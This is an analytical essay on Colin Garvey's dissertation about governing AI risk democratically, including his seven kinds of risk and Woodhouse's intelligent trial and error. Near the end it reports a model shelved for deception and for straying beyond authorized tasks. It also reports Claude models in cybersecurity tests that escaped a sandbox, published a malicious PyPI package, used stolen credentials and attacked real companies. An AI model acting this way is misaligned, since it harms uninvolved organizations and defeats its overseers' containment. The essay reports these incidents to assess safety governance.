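# Colin Garvey's dissertation on reducing AI risk through democratic governance

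## What is the dissertation, and how was it researched?

*Averting A.I. Catastrophe: Improving Democratic Intelligence for Technological Risk Governance* is Colin Garvey's doctoral dissertation on the risks of artificial intelligence and how democracies might govern them. He completed it in August 2019 in the department of science and technology studies (STS) at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. STS examines how science and technology shape society and how society shapes them. Garvey argues that AI's risks come largely from who makes the decisions about the technology and how they make them. If that is right, better engineering alone cannot remove the risks, because it leaves the same people deciding in the same way.

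Garvey began by asking what the risks of AI are and what people can do about them. He calls the second question his central one. By 2019 he had extended the first to ask who is creating the risks. He studies the people who build, fund, own and use AI, and those who bear the consequences, rather than the technology itself.

Garvey answers the first question with what he calls the AI risk horizon, a map of seven kinds of risk: military, political, economic, social, environmental, psycho-physiological and existential. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He traces all seven to technocratic decision making in AI research and development, in which technical experts and executives make the decisions and exclude most of the people affected. To answer the second question, he uses a twenty-point framework to identify barriers to better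 governance and propose ways around them.

This account of the thesis draws on a few short documents. The abstract in Rensselaer's repository summarizes the finished work. Two student papers, which Garvey presented in New Orleans in February 2018, describe it in progress. Garvey (2017), *AI Risk Mitigation through Democratic Governance*, outlined the whole project for a conference on AI and ethics. Garvey (2018), *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the twenty points for AAAI, a large general conference on AI. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where Garvey went next as a postdoctoral fellow, also published an interview, *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey* (2020). Details that appear only in the student papers describe the plan, and the thesis may have departed from it.

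### Garvey's route to the subject

Garvey came to AI from outside computing. He earned his first degree, in Japanese literature and language and in media studies, from Vassar College in 2008, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022). He then taught English in Japan for four years and became a Zen Buddhist monk. In 2014, according to Stanford HAI, he returned to the United States and entered the STS doctoral program at Rensselaer.

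That date may be a little late. Four years of teaching after a 2008 degree would end in 2012, and his CV lists a National Science Foundation fellowship from 2012 to 2014 called "Triple Helix", which funded graduate students in Rensselaer's STS department. The discrepancy matters little, since the AI work on his CV begins in 2015, the year he received his master's degree.

The year 2014 matters because a public argument about AI risk began then. The physicist Stephen Hawking co-wrote a newspaper editorial warning that AI could have catastrophic consequences if people did not learn how to avoid its risks. In his outline of the project, Garvey treats Hawking's opinion pieces as the turning point for a field that had historically paid little attention to risk. He also thinks the debate started badly, because the first alarms were about human extinction and, as others repeated them, that topic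 crowded out more nuanced views. Elon Musk called AI more dangerous than North Korea's nuclear weapons and Mark Zuckerberg defended it as essentially risk-free, which did not help most people judge whether it was dangerous. Garvey objects to both camps on practical grounds. He argues that neither gives anyone a reason to try to guide AI's development, since nothing needs to be done if the optimists are right and nothing will help if the pessimists are.

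Garvey begins the abstract of his dissertation with public concern about AI. He writes that AI scientists, developers and entrepreneurs had long dismissed this concern as the irrational fear of ignorant people duped by an unscrupulous media, but that a growing body of evidence was now bearing it out. He and Chandler Maskal separately tested the claim about the media with a sentiment analysis of news coverage, which Garvey lists among his 2020 articles. The results did not support the claim that the media had a negative bias against AI. The analysis could not show whether the public's worries were sound, which would take evidence about AI itself.

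Garvey's advisor was Edward J. (Ned) Woodhouse, who had studied since the 1980s how societies handled nuclear power, genetic engineering and other hazardous technologies. Garvey's title adds "A.I." to the middle of *Averting Catastrophe*, the title of a 1986 book by Woodhouse and Joseph Morone. The twenty points also come from Woodhouse, as part of an approach to risky technology that he calls intelligent trial and error.

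Langdon Winner's role in the project is less certain. Winner, a political theorist best known for arguing that technical objects can have political qualities, held a chair in the same department. Garvey's 2022 CV lists him as a referee, directly after Woodhouse, but a referee need not have examined the thesis. The repository record names no committee, and Garvey mentions only Woodhouse in the Stanford interview, so Winner's formal role, if he had one, is unconfirmed. There is better evidence of an intellectual connection. In 2017 Garvey organized three linked conference sessions titled "Making Sense of Autonomous Technologies, 40 Years Later", apparently to mark the anniversary of Winner's 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*.

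### Conferences, interviews and documents

Garvey's research is qualitative. He attended AI conferences as a participant observer, taking part in the events while studying the people at them. He also conducted semi-structured interviews, preparing topics but letting the conversation depart from them, and analyzed primary documents and scholarly literature.

Garvey gives more detail in his student papers, where he lists documents from AI institutions and technology companies, policy papers from governments and private organizations, and interviews with technical experts, social scientists and "concerned laypeople". He also reports observing laboratories and conferences in the United States and Japan. Japan was a natural second site for Garvey, who describes himself as fluent in Japanese. He translated more than 75 scientific articles and abstracts between 2014 and 2018, and in the same year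 as the thesis he published a history of the Fifth Generation project, Japan's state-backed AI program of the 1980s.

In the 2019 abstract, Garvey doesn't mention Japan or laboratories, and the only interviewees he mentions are experts. This may mean nothing, since abstracts are short, but it leaves unclear how much the laypeople contributed, which is an awkward gap in a work about the exclusion of ordinary people from decisions. He also doesn't give the number of interviews or break them down by employer or country, so a reader of the abstract can't tell whether the experts were mostly university researchers or mostly people with a say in what companies build.

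Garvey argues that a researcher who lets technical experts define what counts as a risk will probably reproduce the hype around AI, along with the experts' habit of looking for the source of danger in the technology and never in the organizations around it. He therefore interviews experts without adopting their categories, and treats them as part of what he is studying. This is normal practice in STS, and it suits the question of how insiders think and decide, such as which worries people raise at a conference and which they laugh off, whom a developer regards as having a legitimate say, and what a funder considers somebody else's problem. A survey or a technical benchmark would miss most of that.

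Access is a difficulty, though. Garvey reports in his preliminary findings that decision making in military and industrial settings is top-down and opaque, and that it gives authority only to technical experts and business executives. Conferences are about the most public part of the AI world, but the choices he most wants to explain are made in company boardrooms and defense ministries, where the same opacity would keep out a sociologist. Interviews and leaked or published documents can fill some of the gap, but only second-hand.

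Evidence of this kind also cannot show how likely a harm is. Even candid accounts from a hundred engineers would not establish the probability of an AI-caused war. Garvey has to rely on other people's studies for the size of the risks, and he uses them cautiously. On job losses, he cites a well-known estimate that automation puts 47% of the American workforce at risk and a later figure of 9% across the OECD countries, and he fairly concludes only that experts are uncertain. His claim that AI endangers a majority of people likewise has to rest on the literature he reviewed, since his fieldwork adds little support for it.

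The causal claim is even harder to establish. Observation can show that a small group makes the decisions about AI. But to show that the risks arise *because* a small group makes them, a researcher would want to compare AI with similar technologies that are under more democratic control and have caused fewer or milder harms. Woodhouse's earlier work on nuclear power and genetic engineering provides some material for this, and Garvey acknowledges that more comparative research is needed, at least to find out whether AI presents obstacles to democratic control that other technologies do not.

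### From the student papers to the thesis

Garvey had been developing the project for several years before the New Orleans conferences. According to his list of talks, he spoke on AI's risks and their governance at the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology in November 2015, and compared the United States with Japan at a meeting of historians of technology in Singapore in June 2016. The phrase "intelligent trial and error" first appears in the title of a talk he gave at Rice University that December. Through 2017 he presented versions of his argument about democratization at four more meetings. His audiences were mainly historians and STS scholars, so the two short papers of February 2018 gave him an unusual chance to make his case directly to AI researchers.

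In the outline he wrote for the ethics conference, Garvey divided the dissertation into three parts. He would first set out the seven dimensions of risk and ask who creates each of them and who suffers. Next he would examine the strategies for reducing risk that he had found in his fieldwork. He already considered these insufficient because they dealt with narrowly technical questions of safety and ignored the economic and political setting in which people make the decisions. In the last part, he would use Woodhouse's framework to ask how the structure of decision making contributes to risk and what changes might help. He also meant to ask, at the end, what the case of AI could teach about the framework.

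The 2019 abstract follows roughly the same order as the outline, from the seven kinds of risk to their political source and then to the twenty points. Garvey lists no chapters there and does not mention the review of existing safety strategies or the closing reflection on the framework, so the outline is the best available guide to how he meant those parts to fit. He did keep his aim of learning something general from AI. Stanford HAI's undated profile *Shunryu Colin Garvey* (he has since added his Buddhist name) presents AI as his case study for the broader question of how societies can govern controversial technologies more safely, fairly and wisely.

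Garvey's most substantial revision was to the seventh kind of risk, which was "spiritual" in the outline but had become "existential" by August 2019. The outline had left out existential risk. Garvey wanted to disrupt what he saw as a singular focus on extinction, and he set aside "Terminator-like scenarios" before discussing military risk. He does not explain the change in the abstract.

Garvey still had the worry behind the old category. Asked in 2020 how his Buddhism related to his interest in AI, he told Stanford HAI that he saw a huge risk of "a profound kind of spiritual suffering", and he pointed to deaths of despair in the United States and to rising depression and suicide among teenagers. But when he listed his categories in the same interview, he included "psychosocial" and "existential" and not "spiritual". Perhaps he had folded the idea into the psychological category, or perhaps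 he included "existential" instead because he thought readers who cared about AI risk would not take seriously a list without the risk most of them had heard of.

Whatever the motive, the substitution gave Garvey more to prove. In 2017 he could tell people worried about extinction that they were overlooking other harms, without judging whether their own worry was sound. In the thesis, extinction is one of seven risks that he attributes to the same political cause, so he has to explain how technocratic decision making could cause human extinction as well as biased software and lost jobs.

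## Why does Garvey treat AI risk as a political problem?

Garvey argues that technical experts define the risks of AI narrowly, as faults in machines, and that anyone who also studies the people around the machines will find seven kinds of risk. In each, some people profit while others bear the danger and have little say over what companies and armies build. He concludes that the way people make decisions about AI is itself a source of risk. The early steps of this argument are fairly easy to accept, but the conclusion is harder, partly because he has to make it cover human extinction, which would also kill the people in charge.

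### The "Terminator Syndrome"

Garvey thinks that experts overlook social causes of danger and that they attribute outsiders' disagreement to journalists frightening the public with killer robots. Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, named this belief the "Terminator Syndrome". The name plays on the film, but they chose it because the belief can terminate public engagement with AI before it begins. A scientist who thinks the public has just absorbed bad journalism has little reason to talk to the public or to journalists.

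Garvey and Maskal tested the claim that news coverage of AI is negative, using data from 1956, the year the field began, to 2018. According to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024), their sources included the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, Reuters and CNBC. They scored the text with Google's Cloud Natural Language API, a commercial service that rates the tone of a passage from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), and added some qualitative analysis. They concluded only that the evidence did not support the claim, but Xian and colleagues say that most of the coverage was positive. That fits with Fast and Horvitz's (2016) finding that thirty years of discussion of AI in the *New York Times* had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI had grown.

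Automated scores like these are crude. The service rates the emotional tone of the words, not the writer's opinion of AI. A calm report that AI will eliminate thousands of jobs could come out neutral, and a grim article about a war could come out negative even if it praised the software. A score near zero may mean that a text is flat, or that its praise and alarm cancel out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites Garvey and Maskal's study as an example of work that relies on black-box methods, whose results are hard to interpret or break down. An average over six decades also doesn't rule out that a few memorable articles caused most of the fear.

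The data also stop four years before ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues compared 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after its launch in November 2022. They used software to label the situation each sentence described, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic, rather than to score tone. Coverage rose tenfold, and journalists began associating AI more closely with danger. Xian and colleagues, who collected 24,827 articles on generative AI from 2018 to 2023, still found a mostly neutral to positive tone, except in articles about regulation and security.

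None of this settles whether the press is biased against AI in particular, since journalists may be negative about everything. To compare coverage of AI with coverage of other subjects, Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to rate 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other things. Twelve news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East had published the articles between January 2022 and September 2024. A North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, more than double the figure for any other region, but a North American article about something else had a 40.8% chance. This is better evidence against the Terminator Syndrome than Garvey and Maskal's own, and it comes from a period when journalists had become more alarmed about AI.

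Other findings support Garvey's worry about who gets to define the risks. Ryazanov and colleagues cite Brennen and colleagues, who found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both the United States and Britain, and that journalists favored experts from industry over academics. Xian and colleagues cite a study of four American and British newspapers by Sun and colleagues, who found the perspectives of ordinary citizens notably absent. Any press bias here seems to favor experts.

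### Seven kinds of risk

Garvey's broader view of AI risk includes harms that a safety engineer might consider outside their responsibility. He described four of the categories in his outline of the project and mentioned most of the others in interviews and abstracts.

- Military risk comes from autonomous weapons, among other things. Garvey names the United States, China and Russia as the leaders in developing them. Supporters argue that these weapons will save lives, while he expects them to bring many new problems.
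- Political risk comes from tools that help elites manipulate opinion. His example is the American presidential election of 2016, when new modeling techniques let campaigners aim messages at the groups most open to manipulation.
- Economic risk is mainly the loss of jobs to automation, on which, as he points out, expert estimates differ widely.
- Social risk includes discrimination. AI systems that learn from human data reproduce the biases in the data, and he cites reports of this in criminal sentencing.
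- Environmental risk is the thinnest category. Garvey gives no example of it in the abstract, the student papers or the Stanford interview. The electricity and water that data centers consume are an obvious candidate.
- Psycho-physiological risk is harm to body and mind. Garvey told Stanford HAI that driverless cars might cause physical suffering, and that he also feared psychological and personal suffering.
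- Existential risk is the category he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and, in its popular form, with a Terminator robot killing everyone.

The categories overlap (killer robots could fit at least three of them), and they mix harms that have already happened with one that nobody has observed. Garvey connects them by asking who benefits and who is at risk in each domain. He concludes that "one person's risk is another's profit", which is plainly true for several of the categories. An employer who automates a warehouse saves the wages that the workers lose. A court that adopts a scoring program saves time, but a defendant it misjudges may spend longer in prison.

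### How unequal risk could become greater risk

So far, Garvey's complaint is about fairness. A society could distribute the dangers of AI unfairly without making them larger. To argue that unfairness also increases risk, he needs a reason to think decisions would be safer if the people in danger had a say in them.

Garvey comes closest to explaining why when he discusses privacy. His example is a company that trains a model on people's data without their consent. He told Stanford HAI that this could be called an ethical problem, but that the label doesn't tell anyone how to solve it. He would rather say that the company made the decision without anyone there to represent the public and defend its right to privacy. That description suggests a remedy, which is to include such a representative in the decision.

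Garvey's underlying idea seems to be that people take more risks when others will bear the losses, a pattern economists would recognize. This explains privacy violations and biased software fairly well. It explains extinction risk less well, because an executive can't profit from extinction. Garvey's best explanation for that risk is competition. He told Stanford HAI that a decades-long AI cold war with China would be a race to the bottom. In his paper on the twenty-point framework, he argued that the rapid pace of AI research discourages developers from taking strict precautions at the start. A company or government that slows down bears all the disadvantages of delay but shares the benefits of its caution with everyone, so competitors could all run a risk that none of them wants.

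This political explanation of existential risk is plausible, but it makes rivalry the cause more than technocracy. Democracies can race too. Elected governments have built large nuclear arsenals, often with their voters' support, and a public that feared China might well demand faster work on AI.

The argument may also be too easy to confirm. After almost any accident, a critic can find someone whom the decision makers didn't consult and claim that consulting them would have prevented it. This is another reason Garvey needs comparisons with technologies under more democratic control.

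### Stories of inevitability

Garvey argues that few people object to how decisions about AI are structured partly because the usual stories about AI make it look as if there is no decision to take. In the utopian story, building a machine smarter than humans is the next step in evolution, and in the dystopian story that machine destroys us. Both encourage technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed course to which society can only adapt. He told Stanford HAI that someone who accepts this has nothing left to say except "I'd better adapt". Public discussion then focuses on how to live with AI's effects rather than on which effects to choose.

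He also objects that these stories treat AI as a single thing that is good or bad. In his framework paper, he writes that this leaves people only two positions, for and against. Somebody who wants medical AI but not autonomous weapons has no obvious side to join. His map of separate risks is partly meant to show such people specific decisions that could go differently.

Garvey goes further and says that people use the narrative of inevitability politically, to impair the public's thinking. His example is the arms race, where advocates of military spending say that America has no choice but to defeat China. This shows that the narrative is useful to some people, but not that they tell it cynically, and many of them probably believe it. Garvey's argument doesn't depend on this claim about motive, because a belief in inevitability favors whoever is already building AI, regardless of why people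 hold it.

Garvey is less fair to the pessimists. Hawking's editorial warned of catastrophe *if* people failed to learn how to avoid the risks, which is hardly fatalism. Elon Musk, whom Garvey uses as an example of alarm, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Fear of extinction has coexisted with a good deal of political activity, and may have caused some of it.

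### Winner's theory of political technology

Langdon Winner had been making similar arguments since the 1970s, but it is unclear how much, if anything, Garvey took from him. Garvey writes in his framework paper that the framework draws on the philosophy of technology, but he doesn't cite Winner in either student paper or name him in the abstract.

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that we can judge machines by the power and authority they embody, as well as by their efficiency and side effects. He described two ways a technology can be political. The design or arrangement of a device can settle an issue within a community, as a law might. A technology can also be what he called inherently political, meaning that it requires a particular kind of political relationship, or at least fits one kind much better than another. His clearest example is the atomic bomb, because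 any society that keeps one needs a centralized, rigid chain of command to control it, however democratic the society is otherwise.

His best example of a design that settles an issue is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. The machine cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose in a single pass. Because it handles tomatoes roughly, breeders developed tougher varieties, which tasted worse. A harvester cost more than $50,000, so it was practical only for large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while total production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Farmworkers' lawyers sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a few private interests.

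Winner thought the researchers wanted to harvest tomatoes efficiently, which they did, and that no one had plotted against the farmworkers. But the researchers worked within a long-standing arrangement in which scientific research and large agricultural businesses supported each other, so the results tended to favor the same people. Garvey could say much the same of AI, since a developer can build something that transfers money and security from one group to another without wishing harm on anyone.

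The most famous example in Winner's essay is weaker. Robert Moses directed the building of many of New York's parks and highways in the mid-twentieth century. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had the bridges over the Long Island parkways built low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. Joerges disputed this in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), pointing out that the rules already barred buses and commercial vehicles from the parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to exclude them, and that visitors could reach Long Island by other routes. When two critics took the article for a debunking, Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999) that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account. He was more interested in what scholars used the story for, and he thought the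 power of a built object depends more on the authority behind it than on its shape.

With this correction, Winner loses his most vivid example of deliberate exclusion by design. His tomato harvester example still holds, since it never depended on anyone's secret intentions, and so does his argument about the atomic bomb. The correction may even help Garvey. If a traffic rule kept the buses out, rather than the low bridges, then Garvey is right to look for politics among the people who make the rules.

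In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), which reprints the essay, Winner called determinism too sweeping and proposed "technological somnambulism" instead. He thought people sleepwalk through changes that remake the conditions of their lives. They see a tool as something to pick up and put down, so they leave its making to engineers and concern themselves only with its use. Winner compared this to signing a contract and learning the terms afterwards. His sleepwalkers don't notice that there is a choice, whereas the people who worry Garvey believe that somebody or something has already made it. A public debate might help sleepwalkers notice the choice, but it would do less for convinced determinists, who would use it to discuss how to adapt.

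Winner's idea that some technologies fit certain forms of control better than others is awkward for Garvey. If training the most capable models takes billions of dollars and tight security, AI may fit centralized control much better than popular control. Reformers would then have to deal with the technology's requirements as well as its owners.

### Would different decision makers produce a safer model?

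Many AI safety researchers would object to Garvey's argument on more basic grounds. They work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a model rather than write its behavior line by line, so it can acquire tendencies that nobody chose. If a citizens' assembly took over an AI company and trained the next model with the same methods, the model would have the same faults. The assembly couldn't make the model honest by voting, and if nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliable, the assembly wouldn't know either.

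I think this objection is right but limited. It counts against Garvey's boldest claim, in the dissertation's abstract, that risks in all seven dimensions emerge from the technocratic structure of decision making, because some of the risk comes from how the models work. It doesn't refute the more modest claim in his earlier outline that purely technical approaches are insufficient. A faulty model in a laboratory harms few people. How many it harms later depends on whether someone releases it, how much they test it first and what they count as passing, and engineers have no special right to make those decisions alone.

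A recent case shows both sides. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

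Technical work was indispensable here. Public deliberation would not have revealed that the model was deceptive, and a panel of citizens would have had no basis for a judgment without the test results. The outcome is also some evidence against Garvey's account, which would lead one to doubt that a small group of experts and executives would give up a product launch for safety, as this group did.

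But OpenAI alone set the standard, ran the tests, judged the results and chose to hold the model back. The people whom a deceptive model might have harmed had no part in these decisions, and would have had none if the company had lowered the standard and released the model. In 2018 Garvey asked whether private self-governance could deal adequately with conflicts of interest. One good decision doesn't show that it can, because a company under more commercial pressure, or with a less cautious safety chief, could release a model with the same test results.

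## How does intelligent trial and error work, and does it suit AI?

If AI is dangerous partly because of how people make decisions about it, Garvey needs to explain how to make good decisions about a dangerous technology. He uses an approach from his advisor, Edward Woodhouse, called intelligent trial and error (ITE), which grew out of a study of disasters that had not happened. Under ITE, people take precautions early, proceed gradually, and organize in advance to find and correct their mistakes.

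### Five technologies and no catastrophe

In *Averting Catastrophe*, first published in 1986, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. They studied nuclear power, toxic chemicals, recombinant DNA research, the greenhouse effect and damage to the ozone layer. They had expected to find that the government had managed the risks badly, but instead found what they called "a surprisingly intelligent process".

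The clearest example is recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed putting DNA from a virus that causes tumors in some animals into a common human gut bacterium. Colleagues feared that an infected laboratory worker might start an epidemic of an unknown disease, and Berg canceled the experiment. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to put off the experiments that looked most hazardous, and they voluntarily complied. Researchers agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded such research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

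The NIH banned six classes of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms. For the rest, it required more containment the greater the potential hazard. Physical containment meant air locks, shower rooms and equipment for decontaminating the air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that they would do little harm if physical containment failed.

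With these protections in place, scientists began testing whether the danger was real. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the standard laboratory strain, and all the bacteria died within a few days. Researchers took stool cultures from 64 laboratory workers over two years and never found the strain. To test a worst case, they put the DNA of a virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations made the mice ill, and at a much lower rate than the virus itself would have. Some critics were not reassured, because that one combination had opened a new route for the disease. But the NIH relaxed its rules four times between 1978 and 1982, and by spring 1982 it no longer had a category of prohibited experiments.

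Morone and Woodhouse drew five strategies from their cases: protect against the worst outcome, err on the side of caution, test the risks, learn from experience, and set priorities among the many things that could go wrong. Regulators should begin with strict precautions, find out as much as they safely can, then tighten or loosen the precautions accordingly.

### Was it luck?

Morone and Woodhouse concede that luck explains part of the good record, and that some consequences had not yet appeared. In *And Grappling With Its Risks*, a review of the book, Lowrance discussed its question alongside the then-recent disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. None of these refutes the claim as Morone and Woodhouse framed it, because Bhopal and Chernobyl happened abroad, and Challenger killed seven people, while they had in mind threats that could kill thousands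 a year. But this framing excludes a lot, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed at least two thousand people at a plant that belonged to the American company Union Carbide.

The claim that there had been "no catastrophe" also depends on which harms one counts. Morone and Woodhouse report that workplace and consumer chemicals and air and water pollution together caused 4 to 10% of American cancer deaths, many of them through hazards such as asbestos. Cancer killed more than 450,000 Americans a year in the mid-1980s, so even the lower figure comes to about 18,000 deaths a year. That is arguably a catastrophe by their own threshold, though the deaths were spread over time and place.

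The recombinant DNA case has a different weakness, because it doesn't show that precautions averted a disaster. If the laboratory strain could not survive in the human gut, the air locks may have prevented nothing. The case does show a sensible way to find out that a danger is small without risking an epidemic.

Actual accidents are better evidence. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, design flaws, bad maintenance and operators' mistakes combined to cause the worst accident in the history of the American nuclear industry. Yet the accident exposed people living within fifty miles to, on average, less than 1% of the radiation they get from their surroundings in a year. Bhopal had about as many errors, but its cooling unit was off, its equipment for burning escaped gas was out for repair, and its spare tank was full. The backup protections seem to have made the difference,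 though two accidents are limited evidence.

The two atmospheric cases were still unfinished in 1986. Morone and Woodhouse thought international cooperation on ozone was improbable, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit ozone-depleting chemicals the following year. No country had gone beyond research on the greenhouse effect, and Morone and Woodhouse doubted that effective action would come soon. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, describes their book as useful but fairly limited in scope and depth, which seems right. The book is a good source of strategies, but its five cases can't establish how often those strategies work.

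### Why not calculate the answer in advance?

Both men had worked at Yale for the political scientist Charles Lindblom, and they dedicated the book to him. Lindblom thought that nobody can fully analyze a complex choice. To find the best policy by analysis alone, an official would have to list every option, predict the possible results of each and their probabilities, and rank the results by a consistent set of values. Hardly anyone has the information, the time or the settled values to do this, so officials compare a few options, try one, watch what happens and adjust.

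The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced this problem in 1982, when it tried to define how safe a reactor had to be. It proposed that a neighbor's risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in accidents of any kind. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so 200 people living near a reactor could expect 0.1 accidental deaths a year. The target allowed a thousandth of that, 0.0001, or one death in 10,000 years of operation. An industry of a hundred reactors would need centuries of experience to show that it had met the target.

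The alternative was to calculate the odds of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, pipes and other parts, which assumes that the analysts have thought of every way an accident could start. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that such estimates are good for finding the weak points in a design but cannot show how safe the design is.

Trial and error requires that errors be bearable and that people find out about them reasonably soon. Where either condition fails, Morone and Woodhouse advise changing the situation until it holds. This can mean first containing damage that could be severe, or trying several approaches at once when results will take too long to arrive, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium enrichment.

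Lindblom also gave Woodhouse a reason to involve more people. He argued that when people with different interests press their own case, they correct one another's errors, and policy improves even if none of them is trying to improve it. Lindblom called this the intelligence of democracy. He and Woodhouse later wrote a book on policy making together, and Garvey cites it as the source of the framework's democratic theory.

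### Garvey's twenty questions

In his 2018 paper, Garvey presents Woodhouse's framework as five strategies with four questions each.

| Strategy | Questions |
|---|---|
| Public deliberation | Did deliberation begin early in development? Are people debating as wide a range of concerns as is feasible? How well informed are they? Is the debate deep and recurring, or short and superficial? |
| Democratic decision making | Do all significant stakeholders have representation? Is the process highly transparent? Do advocates or critics bear the burden of proof? Do several groups share the authority to decide? |
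| Prudence | Are there stringent precautions from the start, such as containment? Are there extra precautions for worst cases and unknown dangers? Does the technology scale up gradually, or do its makers rush it to market? How easily can they recall, update or end it? |
| Preparation for learning | How stringent is testing before release? Do groups with different interests monitor the technology, with enough money to do it well? What capacity is there to correct errors? How strong are the incentives to correct them? |
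| Appropriate expertise | What can counteract innovators' conflicts of interest? Are there studies of how the organizations could learn better? How much expert help do disadvantaged groups get? How many skilled communicators can reach the wider public? |

Garvey's list of five strategies differs from the 1986 list. Prudence and preparation for learning clearly come from the earlier list, but priority setting is gone and the other three strategies are new. Garvey told Stanford HAI that Woodhouse identified the five strategies by asking how people had averted catastrophe, which makes the evidence for the democratic ones sound stronger than it is.

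In the book's most successful case, scientists largely governed themselves. The government ordered the NIH to add public-interest representatives to its advisory committee only in 1978, when the controversy was already fading. Morone and Woodhouse credit concerned outsiders with spotting errors and pressing for quick corrections, but this is a smaller role than sharing authority over decisions.

The book also covers only some of the AI risks Garvey maps. Morone and Woodhouse excluded military technology and cited unemployment caused by industrial robots as an example of an important problem outside their inquiry.

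A rater scores a technology by giving it 1 to 5 points on each of 20 questions and adding them up. The maximum is 100, so the total is also a percentage. The lowest possible score is 20%, and a technology with all 3s gets 60%. A technology with a 1 on worst-case precautions and 5s on everything else gets 96%, even though its makers have done nothing to prepare for the most dangerous outcomes.

This happens because the questions are weighted equally, so the number of skilled communicators counts as much as containment. Equal weighting also favors the democratic strategies, because twelve questions concern deliberation, decision making and expertise, and only eight concern prudence and learning. A technology rated 5 on those twelve and 1 on the other eight gets 68%, while one with the reverse ratings gets 52%. A widely debated technology with no precautions would therefore score higher than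 a carefully contained one that no outsider had discussed.

Garvey calls the result a grade for democratization, which is more reasonable than calling it a measure of safety. A safety measure would need at least a rule that a technology rated 1 on worst-case precautions fails, whatever its total. The separate ratings are more useful than the sum, for the same reason that reactor risk estimates are better at finding weak points than at proving safety. But Garvey doesn't define in the paper what earns a 2 or a 4, so two honest raters could differ widely. He lists barriers for AI there but doesn't score it, and in the dissertation's abstract he mentions the twenty points but no grade.

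### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Three of the questions, on containment, monitoring and error correction, can be applied to a series of accidents in 2026. This illustration is not Garvey's, and its ratings are rough.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well its Claude AI models could hack. Anthropic asked each model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information, and told it that it had no internet access. The models were actually online because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, and a misconfiguration. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. Claude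 Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

Anthropic would get a low rating for containment, perhaps a 2. The company acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. The NIH had required two layers for its riskier experiments, a sealed laboratory and a bacterium that couldn't survive outside it. Anthropic ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full abilities, which was nearly the opposite of using a weakened bacterium.

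Anthropic's monitoring was no better. It started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. Within days it found three, the earliest from April. The two affected organizations it could reach had noticed nothing. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed some runs with internet access. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which it found after assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

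Garvey also asks whether people with different interests do the monitoring. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents, initially for eight weeks. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) reported in October that METR researchers had received employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. This is an improvement, although METR has the access because Anthropic chose to grant it.

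Anthropic corrected its errors much better than it detected them, and might score a 4. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review began. Before resuming them, it built software to block escape attempts as they happen. It also asked outside testers to verify that each environment was isolated and to tell the model explicitly what it may attack.

Anthropic also corrected its diagnosis. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet. Under the first explanation, sealing the test environment would have seemed to solve most of the problem.

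The company's account also supports Garvey's concern about speed. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks that train models through rewards, faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments.

### Errors that leave no one to learn

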